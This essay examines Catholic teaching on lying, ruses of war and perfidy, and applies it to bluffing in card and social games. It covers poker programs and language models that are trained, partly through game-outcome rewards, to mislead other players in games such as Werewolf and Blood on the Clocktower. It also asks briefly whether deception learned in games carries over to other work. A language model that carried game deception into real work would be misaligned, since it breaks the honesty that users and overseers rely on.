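# Bluffing and feints in games: Catholic moral theology and AI game-playing agents

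## What Catholic teaching counts as a lie, and which games machines play

Catholic moral theology teaches that lying is always wrong, even to save a life. It also allows commanders to lay ambushes in a just war, and its writers have rarely condemned bluffing at poker. Theologians reconcile these positions by distinguishing lying from keeping a secret, tricking an enemy, playing a game and breaking a promise. Game-playing machines are new cases for these distinctions. Some programs bluff at poker at expert level, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, play party games in which some players can win only by misleading the others.

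Cockroach Poker requires bluffing. Under the rules in the University of Waterloo's *Cockroach Poker*, a player slides a card face down to someone else and names an animal, truthfully or not, as in "This is a frog". The receiver can say whether they believe the claim and turn the card over, in which case whoever loses the exchange keeps the card. Or the receiver can look at the card and pass it on with a claim of their own. In *ASK FATHER*, a question column on a Catholic priest's blog, Ferguson responds to a reader who worries that it is a sin to say "This is a frog" about a cockroach, even though a player who only told the truth would lose. Ferguson, also a priest, would argue that it is not. He doubts that the speaker really intends to deceive, because everyone at the table knows that deception is part of the game, and he thinks the case is stronger if all the players heard the rules at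 the outset.

A program can make the same move. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a collection of games for training and testing game-playing software, includes the card game Bluff, or Cheat, in which players try to empty their hands and may misstate which cards they discard. A program that plays it well will sometimes declare one card and put down another. Whether the person or the program has lied depends first on how a lie is defined, and the main Catholic authorities define it slightly differently.

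### Aquinas: speaking against one's own mind

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gives the fullest account in *Lying*, question 110 in the second half of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He starts with truthfulness, the virtue that lying offends against. Truthfulness concerns making things known by signs, and connecting a sign to what it signifies takes reason. He grants that animals also make things known, but by instinct and without intending to. A statement has a moral character only when it comes from the will. Words are the chief signs but not the only ones, so a man who means to convey something false by nodding his head is also lying.

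Aquinas then pulls apart three things that usually come together:

- What the speaker says is false. This is material falsehood.
- The speaker wills to say something false. This is formal falsehood.
- The speaker intends someone to be taken in. This is falsehood in its effect.

A statement is a lie only if the speaker means to say something false. Someone who sends a traveller down the wrong road in good faith has said something materially false but has not lied. Someone who means to name the wrong road but names the right one by mistake has lied, even though the words were true. Aquinas connects the Latin word for a lie, *mendacium*, with speaking *contra mentem*, against one's own mind.

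Aquinas says that the intent to deceive completes a lie but is not part of what makes it one. He compares a lie to a heavy body that some force holds up in the air. The body is still heavy even though it is not falling, and a falsehood that is not meant to deceive anyone is still a lie, even though deceiving is the natural effect of lies. The theologian T. Slater, whose encyclopedia article appears in Catholic Answers' *Lying* (2020), prefers this definition to its rivals and gives a case where they differ. A notorious liar who knows that no one believes him may not intend to deceive anyone, but he still lies if he says something contrary to what he thinks.

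### Augustine and the Catechism: the intent to deceive

Augustine of Hippo, writing more than eight centuries before Aquinas, was less sure. In *De Mendacio* ("On Lying") he imagines two speakers who each know that robbers are waiting on a certain road and that their hearer distrusts them. The first, a friend, says the road is clear so that the hearer will disbelieve him and stay away. The second truthfully says there are robbers so that the hearer will disbelieve him and walk into them. The second speaker did the greater wrong, but Augustine finds that which of them lied depends on how lying is defined.

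| If a lie is... | The friend, who speaks falsely to protect | The other man, who speaks truly to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| saying what one wills to be false | lies | does not lie |
| saying anything with the will to deceive | does not lie | lies |
| speaking with a will to falsehood of either sort | lies | lies |
| saying something false in order to deceive | does not lie | does not lie |

Aquinas's definition is the first of these. Augustine does not choose between them, saying that a falsehood uttered with the will to deceive is plainly a lie, but that whether this alone is a lie "is another question". He is less guarded in his second treatise on the subject, *Contra Mendacium* ("Against Lying"), which defines a lie as "a false signification with will of deceiving" in the English translation published by New Advent.

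The modern *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic doctrine, follows Augustine. Paragraph 2482, in the text of the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reads: "A lie consists in speaking a falsehood with the intention of deceiving." It cites the passage of *De Mendacio* where Augustine left the matter open, so the Catechism has turned what he offered as the undisputed case into a general definition. The next paragraph adds that a person can also lie by acting against the truth to mislead somebody. The Catechism's reasons are partly Aquinas's, since it calls lying a profanation of speech, whose purpose is to communicate known truth. But it puts more weight on the person deceived. Paragraph 2486 says that a lie does violence to another by affecting their ability to know, and that it undermines trust among people.

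The first edition of the Catechism, published in 1992, defined lying as leading into error someone "who has the right to know the truth". Under that definition, bluffing at cards would not have been a lie, because an opponent has no right to know what one holds. *Catéchisme de l'église catholique*, a comparison sheet from the University of Fribourg, shows that the 1997 edition dropped the phrase about the right to know, though the Holy See's English page still carries the older text. Slater had already rejected the same qualification when an earlier writer proposed it, because he thought it placed the evil of a lie only in its social consequences and overlooked the evil in the lie itself.

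Ferguson's answer about the frog relies on the Catechism's definition and on doubt that there is any intent to deceive. That doubt is not enough for a follower of Aquinas, because under Aquinas's definition a speaker can lie without intending to deceive. Catholic writers still disagree about whether a false sentence inside a game is a lie at all.

### How serious a lie is, and what one may hide

Aquinas sorts lies by their purpose. A mischievous lie is meant to harm someone, an officious lie to help someone or prevent some evil, and a jocose lie to amuse. All three are sins, he argues, because words are by nature signs of what is in the mind, and using them to signify something else is disordered whatever good may come of it. The intended good can still make a lie less serious. Because he ranks usefulness above pleasure, he considers a lie told to amuse worse than one told to save a life.

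The authorities disagree about whether jokes are lies. Augustine excludes them at the start of *De Mendacio* because nobody has ever counted them as lies, since the joker's tone and mood clearly show that he does not mean to deceive. Aquinas, answering a similar argument, says that a jocose lie is deceptive by its nature as an act, even if the speaker does not intend to deceive and the manner of telling means that nobody is deceived. Slater follows Aquinas's definition of a lie but holds that something said merely and obviously as a joke cannot be one. He says a statement must be naturally capable of deceiving to have any malice in it.

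Catholic teaching also separates mortal sin, which destroys charity (the love of God and neighbour) in the soul, from venial sin, which is compatible with it. For Aquinas, a lie can be mortal if it falsifies matters of faith or corrupts knowledge that a person needs for their good, such as moral instruction. It can also be mortal if the liar wants to injure a neighbour's person, property or reputation, and it can become mortal through the scandal or damage it causes. Jocose and officious lies are ordinarily venial. In the Catechism's looser version of this distinction, a lie becomes mortal when it gravely injures justice and charity.

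None of this obliges people to tell everything they know. Augustine writes in *Contra Mendacium* that every liar wants to hide the truth, but that a person can hide it without lying. His example is Abraham, who feared for his life in a foreign country and called his wife Sarah his sister. She was his half-sister, so he hid the marriage without saying anything false. Aquinas makes the same distinction. He holds that one may not lie even to rescue another person from danger, whatever the danger, but may prudently hide the truth "by some sort of dissimulation". He defends ambushes in war on related grounds. The Catechism also says that nobody has to reveal the truth to a person who has no right to it.

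Slater recounts that some respected authors stretched this permission to let a servant who had broken a window deny it, provided he silently meant that he had not broken it last year, or with a hatchet. The Jesuit Paul Laymann answered that the words had only their obvious meaning and that the servant was lying. In 1679 the Holy See condemned such private reservations. A narrower allowance survived for phrases whose special meaning is publicly known, as when a servant tells a caller that the master is "not at home" or a prisoner pleads "not guilty".

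According to Aquinas, someone who makes a sincere promise but later changes their mind and breaks it has not lied, because their words matched what they intended at the time. They may have committed a different fault, unfaithfulness.

### Object, end and circumstances

These judgments rest on a general method for assessing any human act, which the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* sets out in paragraphs 1750 to 1754. The method considers the act's object, end and circumstances. The object is what a person deliberately chooses to do, and the end is what they hope to gain by it. The circumstances include the consequences and details such as the amount a thief takes. All three must be good for the act to be good, so a bad end corrupts a good object, as when someone prays in order to be seen praying (paragraph 1755). If the object itself is bad, no end or circumstances can make the act right,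 though they can make it better or worse. The Catechism uses lying as an example of such an object.

Whether the frog player does wrong therefore depends mostly on whether saying "this is a frog" is a lie. If it is, innocent fun cannot justify it, and the low stakes only make it a slight sin. If it is not, the player still needs a decent purpose and decent circumstances. An adult who used the game to win a child's savings would be doing wrong even without lying.

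### The games and the machines

The relevant games differ in what players hide. In poker, players bet on hidden cards, and a large bet on a weak hand may make someone with a better hand fold, without anyone saying anything false. In Stratego, two players each set out forty pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, so a player can advance a weak piece as though it were strong. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and no rule requires them to keep their promises. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which the evil players know one another but the good players don't know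 anyone else's side. The group votes each day on whom to execute, and the lead evil player, the Demon, kills someone each night. To survive, the evil team must tell a plausible false story and maintain it as new information arrives.

Two kinds of machine play these games. The older kind computes a strategy. Libratus, for two-player poker, and Pluribus, for six-player poker, relied on a method in which a program plays against itself, works out how much better its other choices would have done, and makes those choices more likely next time. The method aims for an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Reddi and colleagues measure a strategy's distance from equilibrium by its "exploitability", the amount a perfect opponent could win against it, which is zero at equilibrium. In such a program, a bluff is a probability of betting with a certain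 weak hand. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared a program of this type with one that learned from feedback, in a simplified poker, and found that both bluffed, though the learner bluffed more cautiously and succeeded more often. These programs choose from a short list of actions, and even the six-player BluffJAX version of Werewolf has only seven. The second kind of machine, the language model, writes sentences. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play poker and also Werewolf, in which they make accusations and defend themselves entirely in ordinary language.

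The specialised programs have sometimes been the better players. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly by self-play to an elite human level in a reduced form of Liar's Poker, and it beat leading language models in both hands won and money won. But the two kinds overlap. CICERO, the Diplomacy agent that Meta built in 2022, joined a strategic planner to a language model. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small language models on three social games, partly by rewarding them based on the games' outcomes. One model's win rate against a much stronger opponent rose from 33% to 81% on those games, and from 39% to 54% on three it had not been trained on.

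The problem of the frog divides into several questions. Does a player who bets or pretends to retreat tell anyone anything, and does a player who speaks a falsehood still assert something when the rules call for it? If the players' agreement is what makes a bluff acceptable, how much must they know and accept, and does the agreement cover an opponent who is secretly a machine? A promise in Diplomacy may bind in a way that a bluff does not. Someone is presumably responsible for a program's deceptions, but it is unclear who, or whether a program can intend to deceive at all. Language models also do other work between games, which raises the practical question of whether a model that has learned to deceive in games will do so elsewhere.

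## Ruses in war: what Aquinas permits and forbids

Aquinas defends ambushes in the third article of his question on war. The article is relevant to games because it concerns misleading an opponent who has not agreed to be misled. If Aquinas allows a kind of deception in war, players do not need an agreement to make it lawful, but if he forbids it even in war, the rivalry between players cannot be what excuses it.

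The English translations differ in how broadly they word Aquinas's question. In the older one, New Advent's *Question 40. War*, he asks whether soldiers may lay "ambushes". Alfred Freddoso's translation, *Question 40. War*, uses "insidious tactics", which is closer to the Latin *insidiae* and covers traps and stratagems generally. In both, the permission presupposes a just war, for which Aquinas has already set three conditions: a ruler must have the authority to wage it, the other side must deserve attack through some fault, and the people fighting must intend to promote good or avoid evil.

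### Joshua's ambush at Ai

Aquinas begins, as usual, with objections to his own view. The first is that God commands people to pursue justice by just means, and ambushes look like a kind of fraud. The second is that, as Augustine taught, we must keep faith with everyone, including enemies, and an ambush seems to break faith just as a lie does. The third is that our enemies are our neighbours, so the Golden Rule forbids ambushing them, since nobody wants to be ambushed.

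Augustine had already rejected the idea that we owe honesty only to our own side, which would have been an easy way out of the last two. In *Contra Mendacium*, in New Advent's translation, he argues against a sect that thought it no sin to speak falsely to outsiders, so long as one kept the truth in one's heart. Aquinas does not try to revive the idea.

For the other side, he cites a biblical battle. The defenders of Ai, a Canaanite city, had driven off one Israelite attack. God then told Joshua to set an ambush behind the city. Joshua hid part of his army there, approached with the rest and pretended to run away as before. When the defenders gave chase, the hidden men took the city and set it on fire. Augustine concluded that in a just war, fighting by ambush is as just as fighting openly. According to *The Morality of Deception* (2022), a chapter on medieval warfare, everything medieval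 theologians and canon lawyers wrote about stratagems rested on Augustine's reflections on this episode. They wrote little because they cared more about who could declare a war than about tactics.

Augustine was less certain than the quotation suggests. In *Joshua 8:8*, a page of early commentary on the battle, he approves the ambush but asks whether every attempt to deceive is a lie. If it is, he wonders whether a lie could be just when its victim ought to be deceived. If even that lie is not just, he thinks readers must find some further meaning in the ambush that reconciles it with the truth. Aquinas quotes the approval and omits the doubt, but his own answer addresses it by denying that every deception is a lie.

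### Falsehood and non-disclosure

Aquinas concedes at once that the purpose of these tactics is to deceive. He then separates two ways in which someone's words or deeds can deceive another person:

- **Falsehood or a broken promise.** The deceiver tells the other person something false, or fails to do what he promised. Aquinas says this is always unlawful, and he quotes Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, on the rights of war and covenants that hold even between enemies.
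- **Non-disclosure.** The deceiver does not reveal his purpose or meaning, and the other person goes wrong as a result. This is often lawful, because nobody has to reveal these things all the time. The Church keeps some of its teaching from unbelievers who would mock it, and Aquinas thinks a commander has even more reason to hide his plans. He adds that concealment is part of a soldier's training, citing the Roman strategist Frontinus.

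Both the ruses Aquinas permits and those he forbids can involve words or deeds, and in both the deceiver wants the enemy to be mistaken. Whether a ruse is permitted therefore does not depend on whether it uses speech or action, or on whether the deceiver intends to deceive. The point about intent fits Aquinas's definition of a lie, which does not require that intent.

In the older translation, Aquinas then says that ambushes are not properly "deceptions", which is puzzling because he has just said that they aim to deceive. Freddoso's version, that they are not properly "fraudulent", makes better sense, since it means that an ambush deceives without fraud.

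Aquinas leaves his readers to work out the replies to the objections, and the first two are easy to supply. Concealment is not fraud, and it breaks no faith, since the commander never promised to disclose his plans. Aquinas says more about the Golden Rule. He says that a person who wanted nothing ever to be hidden from him would have a disordered will. So the rule protects only what a reasonable person would want, and reasonable people accept that others keep secrets. An enemy might accept this but still object to being killed by means of a secret. Aquinas would presumably say that the just cause permits the killing, and that the concealment only has to avoid adding a wrong of its own.

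Aquinas applies the same rule to lawyers. In CCEL's *Whether an advocate sins by defending an unjust cause?*, from question 71 of the same part of the *Summa*, an objector argues that if soldiers may lay ambushes, lawyers may produce false witnesses or cite false laws for a good cause. Aquinas replies that soldiers may hide what they mean to do but may not use "fraudulent falsehoods", and that lawyers likewise may keep quiet about whatever might hurt their case but may not use any kind of falsehood. A lawyer who discovers halfway through that his client is in the wrong must give up the case or steer it towards a settlement, but he must not reveal the client's secrets to the other side. A lawyer who knowingly defends an unjust cause sins gravely and owes compensation to the party he has harmed, even if he uses no falsehood.

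### The feigned retreat

Hiding men behind a city is plain concealment. The flight that drew the defenders out is harder to classify, because Joshua wanted them to see his army running and conclude that it was afraid. Aquinas does not mention the flight in his article on ambushes, but a principle he states in New Advent's *Question 111. Dissimulation and hypocrisy* seems to condemn it. There he extends his ban on lying to deeds and things, and says that someone who uses a deed to signify the opposite of what is in him is lying. Joshua would not be excused because he pretended to be weaker than he was, since Aquinas thinks it is a lie even to pretend to be worse than one is.

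Translation makes the conflict look larger than it is. When Aquinas allows people to hide the truth "by some sort of dissimulation", the Latin word is *dissimulatio*, concealing what is so. In question 111 he condemns *simulatio*, pretending what is not so, which the translators also render as "dissimulation". Aquinas holds that a man is guilty if he signifies by his deeds that he is something he is not, but that he need not signify what he is, so he can hide a sin without lying. By this rule the hidden force at Ai is permitted, but the feigned flight still looks like a lie.

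There are at least three ways to reconcile the flight with the rule, and question 111 contains the materials for each.

One is to read the flight as a figure. On the road to Emmaus, the risen Christ acted as though he would walk on past his companions' village. Aquinas, following Augustine, says that a pretence is a lie only when it signifies nothing further, and that this one stood for a truth, such as Christ's coming departure into heaven. He says something similar about David, who changed his behaviour in front of a foreign king. Augustine had suggested the same kind of solution for Ai. This reading may work for scripture, but it doesn't help later commanders, because an ordinary general who feigns a retreat has no hidden truth to convey and wants the enemy to believe what they see.

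Another option is to accept that the flight was a sin and that God approved only the ambush. Aquinas treats Jehu, a king of Israel, similarly. Jehu pretended that he wanted to worship idols so that he could kill the priests of Baal. Aquinas sees no need to excuse him, and says that God rewarded his zeal, not his pretence. But Aquinas also calls Jehu a wicked man, and it is hard to believe that he thought the same of Joshua, since he cites Joshua's battle to show that God authorised stratagems.

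The more promising route is to deny that a retreat asserts anything. *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying* points to a passage where Aquinas says that asserting something takes an act of reason that compares a sign with what it signifies. The army really is withdrawing. Its general could say that he has not offered the movement as a sign of fear and has only kept quiet about why the army is moving and when it will turn round, which would be non-disclosure.

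Later in question 111, however, Aquinas calls an outward deed "a natural sign of the intention". He is discussing people who do good works to win applause. They really do the works, but he still says that they make a lying pretence of a good intention. A real retreat with a secret purpose seems to raise much the same problem.

The two cases can be distinguished, though Aquinas does not do so himself. Almsgiving is by its nature a service to God, so a person who does it in public makes a claim about their motives. Retreating makes no such claim, because armies withdraw not only from fear but also to regroup, reach better ground or set a trap, and an experienced enemy knows this. If that is right, the flight at Ai was non-disclosure, and Aquinas can consistently permit ambushes and forbid lying by deed. But if Joshua's men had thrown down their weapons and begged for mercy, they would have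 been giving a false sign of surrender, and question 111 would have applied to them.

### Machiavelli and Grotius

Later writers kept the ban on breaking promises more firmly than the ban on falsehood. In his *Discourses*, Niccolò Machiavelli praised deceit in war in the early sixteenth century, but only against "an enemy who places no trust in you". His example is Hannibal's feigned retreat, which lured a Roman army into an ambush at Lake Trasimene. Machiavelli saw no glory in breaking one's word or an agreement, even when it wins territory. He was writing about glory, not sin, but he made a distinction close to part of Aquinas's.

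The fullest treatment is in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), a classic of international law by the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He starts with concealment, which he allows because, like Aquinas, he thinks we do not have to tell others everything we know or want. He then turns to active deception, which he calls a feint if it is done by actions and a lie if it is done by words. He disagrees with those who say the two differ because words naturally express the mind and actions do not. He argues that words mean nothing by nature, and that people who cannot speak communicate perfectly well by gesture.

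For Grotius, the difference lies in agreement. People invented words, writing and certain gestures to communicate, and whoever uses these signs is obliged to use them in their accepted sense. Other actions carry no such obligation. The Latin heading in DBNL's *De iure belli ac pacis* contrasts acts that signify "freely" with acts that signify "as if by agreement". A person may therefore walk, run or look frightened as he pleases, even if he foresees that someone will misread it. Grotius adds that the action must either do no harm or do only harm that would be lawful apart from the deceit.

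Grotius applies this to Ai. Joshua's flight "signifies nothing by Institution", so although the defenders could take it for fear, Joshua had no duty to prevent their mistake. The harm that followed was lawful because the war was just. He gives a gentler example from a siege of Rome, when the defenders threw loaves of bread into the enemy camp to hide their shortage of food.

Grotius's rule is neater than anything in Aquinas, but it would also clear the almsgiver who only wants applause, whom Aquinas counts as a liar, since alms signify nothing by agreement either. The two would probably disagree about disguise as well. Grotius lets soldiers use the enemy's arms, clothing and flags because he thinks the customs about such things rest on each side's own choice and bind nobody. Aquinas says that a religious habit signifies a state of life, and that a man who wears it just to look holy is lying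 by wearing it. A soldier who wears the enemy's uniform seems to be doing something similar.

Grotius is also more lenient about words. He defines a lie as speech that violates the hearer's right to judge the speaker's mind freely, and he thinks this right can lapse. According to him, Plato, Xenophon and the Church Father John Chrysostom would allow any lie to an enemy. He does not go that far, but he doubts whether the medieval theologians did better by forbidding all false speech and then permitting silent reservations. He is stricter about promises. In an abridged translation of the same chapter, *What is Lawful in War*, he says that a promise gives even an enemy a right to have it kept, including when the promise is unspoken. For example, anyone who asks for a parley implicitly promises that both sides will be safe while it lasts.

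### Ruses and perfidy in modern law

In current international law, Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. According to the definition quoted by Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, perfidious acts invite an adversary's confidence that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Examples include pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to surrender, and wearing United Nations emblems to appear neutral. Ruses remain lawful, and *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

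The treaty lists misinformation as lawful, so it does not follow Aquinas in forbidding all falsehood. It protects one kind of trust, which lets soldiers accept a surrender or spare a medic without fearing a trap. If fighters often abused that trust, their enemies would stop relying on it, and people who really were surrendering would die. This concern is close to Grotius's point about the parley and to the half of Aquinas's rule that covers broken promises.

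The treaty is narrower than either of them in one respect, because Article 37 applies only if the perfidy leads to death, injury or capture. The US Defense Department's manual, which CCDCOE quotes, is narrower still and suggests that soldiers may sometimes invite this kind of confidence to capture enemies. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the law leaves a gap between prohibited perfidy and permitted ruses, and so fails to stop people from abusing its protections. For instance, fighters who raise a white flag only to escape would fall outside Article 37, although other rules might still prohibit this. Aquinas's rule has no such gap, because a false sign is wrong whether or not anyone is hurt.

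### Four cases

The table applies the three standards to four common tactics.

| Tactic | Aquinas | Grotius | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a force | lawful | lawful | lawful ruse |
| Displaying dummy tanks | doubtful | lawful | lawful ruse |
| Sending the enemy a false radio message | forbidden | left open | usually a lawful ruse |
| Raising a false white flag to attack | forbidden | forbidden | perfidy if it leads to death, injury or capture |

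Dummy tanks are a harder case for Aquinas than a feigned retreat. Soldiers who feign a retreat really do move back, whereas a dummy tank's only use is to make someone think it is a tank. Question 111 explicitly covers signs made with things as well as deeds. But Aquinas is mainly concerned there with people who misrepresent themselves, and a commander could say that he has put some painted wood in a field and left the enemy to draw conclusions. This defence is weaker than Joshua's, since Joshua could point to other reasons why armies retreat. The case is easy for Grotius, because no agreement requires objects in fields to be what they look like.

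Aquinas and modern law differ most clearly on the radio message. If an officer tells the enemy that his tanks are in the north when he knows they are in the south, Aquinas forbids it simply because it is false. Article 37 allows it because the message isn't about anyone's legal protection. But if the same officer falsely radios that his unit is surrendering, and then shoots the soldiers who come to collect it, he commits perfidy.

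Armies can also send false messages to their own side for the enemy to overhear. Grotius discusses an ancient case in which a Roman commander, Flaccus, told others that his colleague had taken a city by storm, and the enemy believed it. Grotius denies that Flaccus lied to the enemy, because he was not speaking to them and speech is mere sound to a bystander. This is plausible when the enemy happens to overhear, but much less so when the sender broadcasts only because he knows the enemy is listening, since the enemy is then his real audience. Aquinas's definition of lying does not depend on who is listening, so for him the message is a lie either way.

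The three standards come closest to agreeing on the white flag. Aquinas has two reasons to forbid raising it falsely. Its meaning depends on agreement, so anyone who raises it falsely asserts something untrue, and anyone who raises it also promises not to fight while the other side approaches.

### What carries over to games

Aquinas's permission for concealment applies fully to games. Poker players who hide their cards and Stratego players who hide the ranks of their pieces do what he allows soldiers and lawyers to do, and they do not need their opponents' consent. Feints are almost as easy to justify, if his two discussions can be reconciled as suggested above. A player who boldly advances a weak Stratego piece really does advance it, and conceals only its rank and purpose.

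In his question on war, Aquinas also considers mock warfare. An objector argues that practising for a lawful activity should be lawful, yet the Church banned tournaments. Aquinas answers that the Church forbids only dangerous exercises that end in killing and plunder, and that the ancients had harmless ones, known as "wars without blood". By that reasoning, a stratagem lawful in battle should also be lawful in a harmless imitation of battle.

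The ban on falsehood also carries over to games, which is a problem for the card player who calls a cockroach a frog. Aquinas forbids a commander to lie to the enemy in a just war, even when lives depend on it, so he could hardly permit a player to lie merely because the other players are opponents. If calling the cockroach a frog is innocent, it must be because the game makes the player's words something other than a real assertion.

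The justification for harm in war does not apply to games. In a just war, the enemy's losses are lawful because he deserves attack for some fault, but an opponent at cards has done nothing wrong. Grotius's condition that the harm must be lawful apart from the deceit therefore needs a different basis in a game, and the obvious one is that the players chose to risk their stakes. Enemies in war may expect ambushes, but they have not agreed to them. Aquinas never claims that they have, and asks only what a person with a well-ordered will could object to.

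Players who know the rules and choose to play have accepted more deception than enemies in war have, so a game might permit deceptions that would be wrong in war. But a game still needs some signs that everyone can trust. Faking a heart attack to see the other players' hands is close to raising a false white flag, because the others stop playing to help.

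## Bluffing by a move: the poker bet and the feint

A poker player can bluff without speaking, by betting heavily on a worthless hand so that someone with a better hand folds. Aquinas holds that people can lie by deeds as well as by words, so she may have lied even though she said nothing. Whether she did depends on whether she asserts anything by betting.

### Does a bet say anything?

Catholic writers broadly agree that a person can lie without words. The philosopher Feser (2012), in *Smith, Tollefsen, and Pruss on lying*, quotes Francis Connell's 1958 manual of moral theology, in which a lie may be "in word, in writing, or in deed". The theologian Janet Smith, who defends some false statements, agrees. In First Things' *On the Square Today* (2011), she avoids the term "assertion" because people usually apply it only to speech.

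Players read bets as signs. Betting big on bad hands loses money whenever someone calls, so a large bet usually indicates a good hand, and a bluffer relies on her opponents thinking so. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) calls a poker bet "an indirect statement about the quality of one's hand". On this view, the bluffer is like Aquinas's man who nods to convey something false.

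A reader commenting on Ferguson's answer about card games takes the opposite view, writing that a player who keeps raising is only telling the opponent, "You must pay to see if my hand is better than yours." The rules of poker support this. Under them, a bet only sets the price of staying in the hand, whatever the bettor holds, and players are free to bet large amounts on bad hands.

Sobel does not think a bluff has to involve a lie, despite his phrase about indirect statements. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false, so a message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. He applies this to feints using a model from Hendricks and McAfee, in which an attacker divides his forces between two fronts and the defender gets only an unreliable signal of where they went. The attacker wants to strike the more valuable front while drawing the defender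 to the other one. Sobel counts this as deception but not as lying, because the signals have no accepted meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* suggests a test, which is whether people have agreed beforehand that an act will stand for a statement. If they have, even silence can be a lie. Bridge partners make such agreements about their bids, so a bid can describe a hand. Poker opponents have no such agreement and no reason to want one. If they began to trust large bets as a guarantee of strength, the first player to bet big with a weak hand would take their money, and the others would stop trusting such bets.

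If players regularly bet large on good hands, a large bet is evidence of a good hand, but it is not an assertion that the player has one. Similarly, someone who leaves home with an umbrella gives the neighbours evidence about the forecast without telling them anything. Signs might acquire a meaning through regular use, without anyone agreeing to it, but the online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* shows a difficulty with this idea. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five, and at a tree the fifth time. If a signal means only what it makes likely, "dog" may just mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", and the speaker never lies. A large bet would likewise mean "probably strong, possibly nothing", and a bluff would fit that meaning.

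The second view is therefore stronger, and some strict opponents of lying accept its conclusion. Feser thinks it wrong to lie even to a murderer at the door, but he says that certain deceptive moves in games are not necessarily lies. Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen, who is also strict but lets players intend to deceive because everyone in the game expects and accepts bluffing. Tollefsen still forbids false assertions in games, so a player may deceive only by letting the opponent draw a false conclusion from something true. A bet meets that condition, since the opponent really must put in 100 chips to see the cards.

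### A worked example

Game theorists can calculate how often a player should bluff. In a simple example, two players are in the last round of betting, with 100 chips in the pot. The first player, the bettor, holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet 100 or check, which means betting nothing. The second player, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. If she bets, he can fold and give up the pot, or pay 100 to see her cards. If she checks, they compare hands and the better one wins.

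Real hands vary more than this, but good players tend to bet their strongest and weakest hands and check the ones in between. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) includes this principle in its playing guide for language models.

If he calls, he loses 100 when she is strong and wins 200, the pot plus her bet, when she is bluffing. He therefore breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff, since in three calls he would lose 100 twice and win 200 once. In general, if the pot is P, the bet is B and the fraction of bets that are bluffs is q, a call earns q(P + B) − (1 − q)B on average. This is zero when q = B/(P + 2B), which here is 100/300, or one third.

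Suppose the bettor has nothing and bluffs. If he folds, she wins the 100 in the pot. If he calls, she loses her 100 bet, so a bluff breaks even when he calls half the time. In general, if he calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, where P is the pot and B is the bet. This is zero when c = P/(P + B).

Each player's break-even point sets the other's frequency, because any other frequency gives the opponent something to exploit. If fewer than a third of her bets are bluffs, he should always fold, and then she should bluff more. If more than a third are bluffs, he should always call, and then she should stop bluffing. At the only equilibrium, a third of her bets are bluffs and he calls half the time, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

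Bluffs make up one third of her bets, but she bluffs with half of her weak hands. In 100 hands, she has 50 strong ones and bets them all. She also bets 25 of her 50 weak hands, making 75 bets in all, and checks the other 25.

The bluffs earn nothing by themselves, but they make her strong hands more profitable. If she never bluffed and her opponent knew it, he would always fold, and she would win 50 pots, or 5,000 chips. With 25 bluffs, she wins 7,500 chips whatever he does. If he always folds, she wins 75 pots, and if he always calls, she wins 200 chips fifty times and loses 100 chips twenty-five times.

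The frequencies change with the size of the bet:

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 200 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

In this example, a caller who knows the theory trusts a bigger bet slightly less than a smaller one, because bigger bets are more often bluffs. A beginner may assume instead that a bigger bet means a better hand.

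### What the caller comes to believe

These numbers provide a possible moral defence of bluffing. If the caller knows the bettor's frequencies, he can correctly infer from her bet that she has two chances in three of being strong, because 50 of her 75 bets are strong. He infers the same odds whether she is bluffing or not, and he knows them when he decides whether to call, so it is hard to identify a false belief that her bluff has given him.

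Sobel's definition of deception counts against this defence. He calls a move deceptive if another available move would have left the opponent with beliefs closer to the truth. The bettor always bets her strong hands, so if she had checked when she had nothing, the caller would have known it. Sobel therefore treats typical bluffs as deceptive even in equilibrium. He also reports a rival view, from Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, that an equilibrium bluff deceives nobody, because beliefs are false only if they conflict with the prior information and the players' equilibrium strategies.

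Sobel's definition is too broad for a moralist who follows Aquinas. It makes partial disclosure deceptive whenever full disclosure is possible, while Aquinas says we need not always reveal our purposes. But the bluff does more than withhold information. The bet raises the caller's estimate of the chance that the bettor is strong from one in two to two in three, when in fact she has nothing. The defence is right about her betting over many hands, but in this hand she has knowingly moved him further from the truth.

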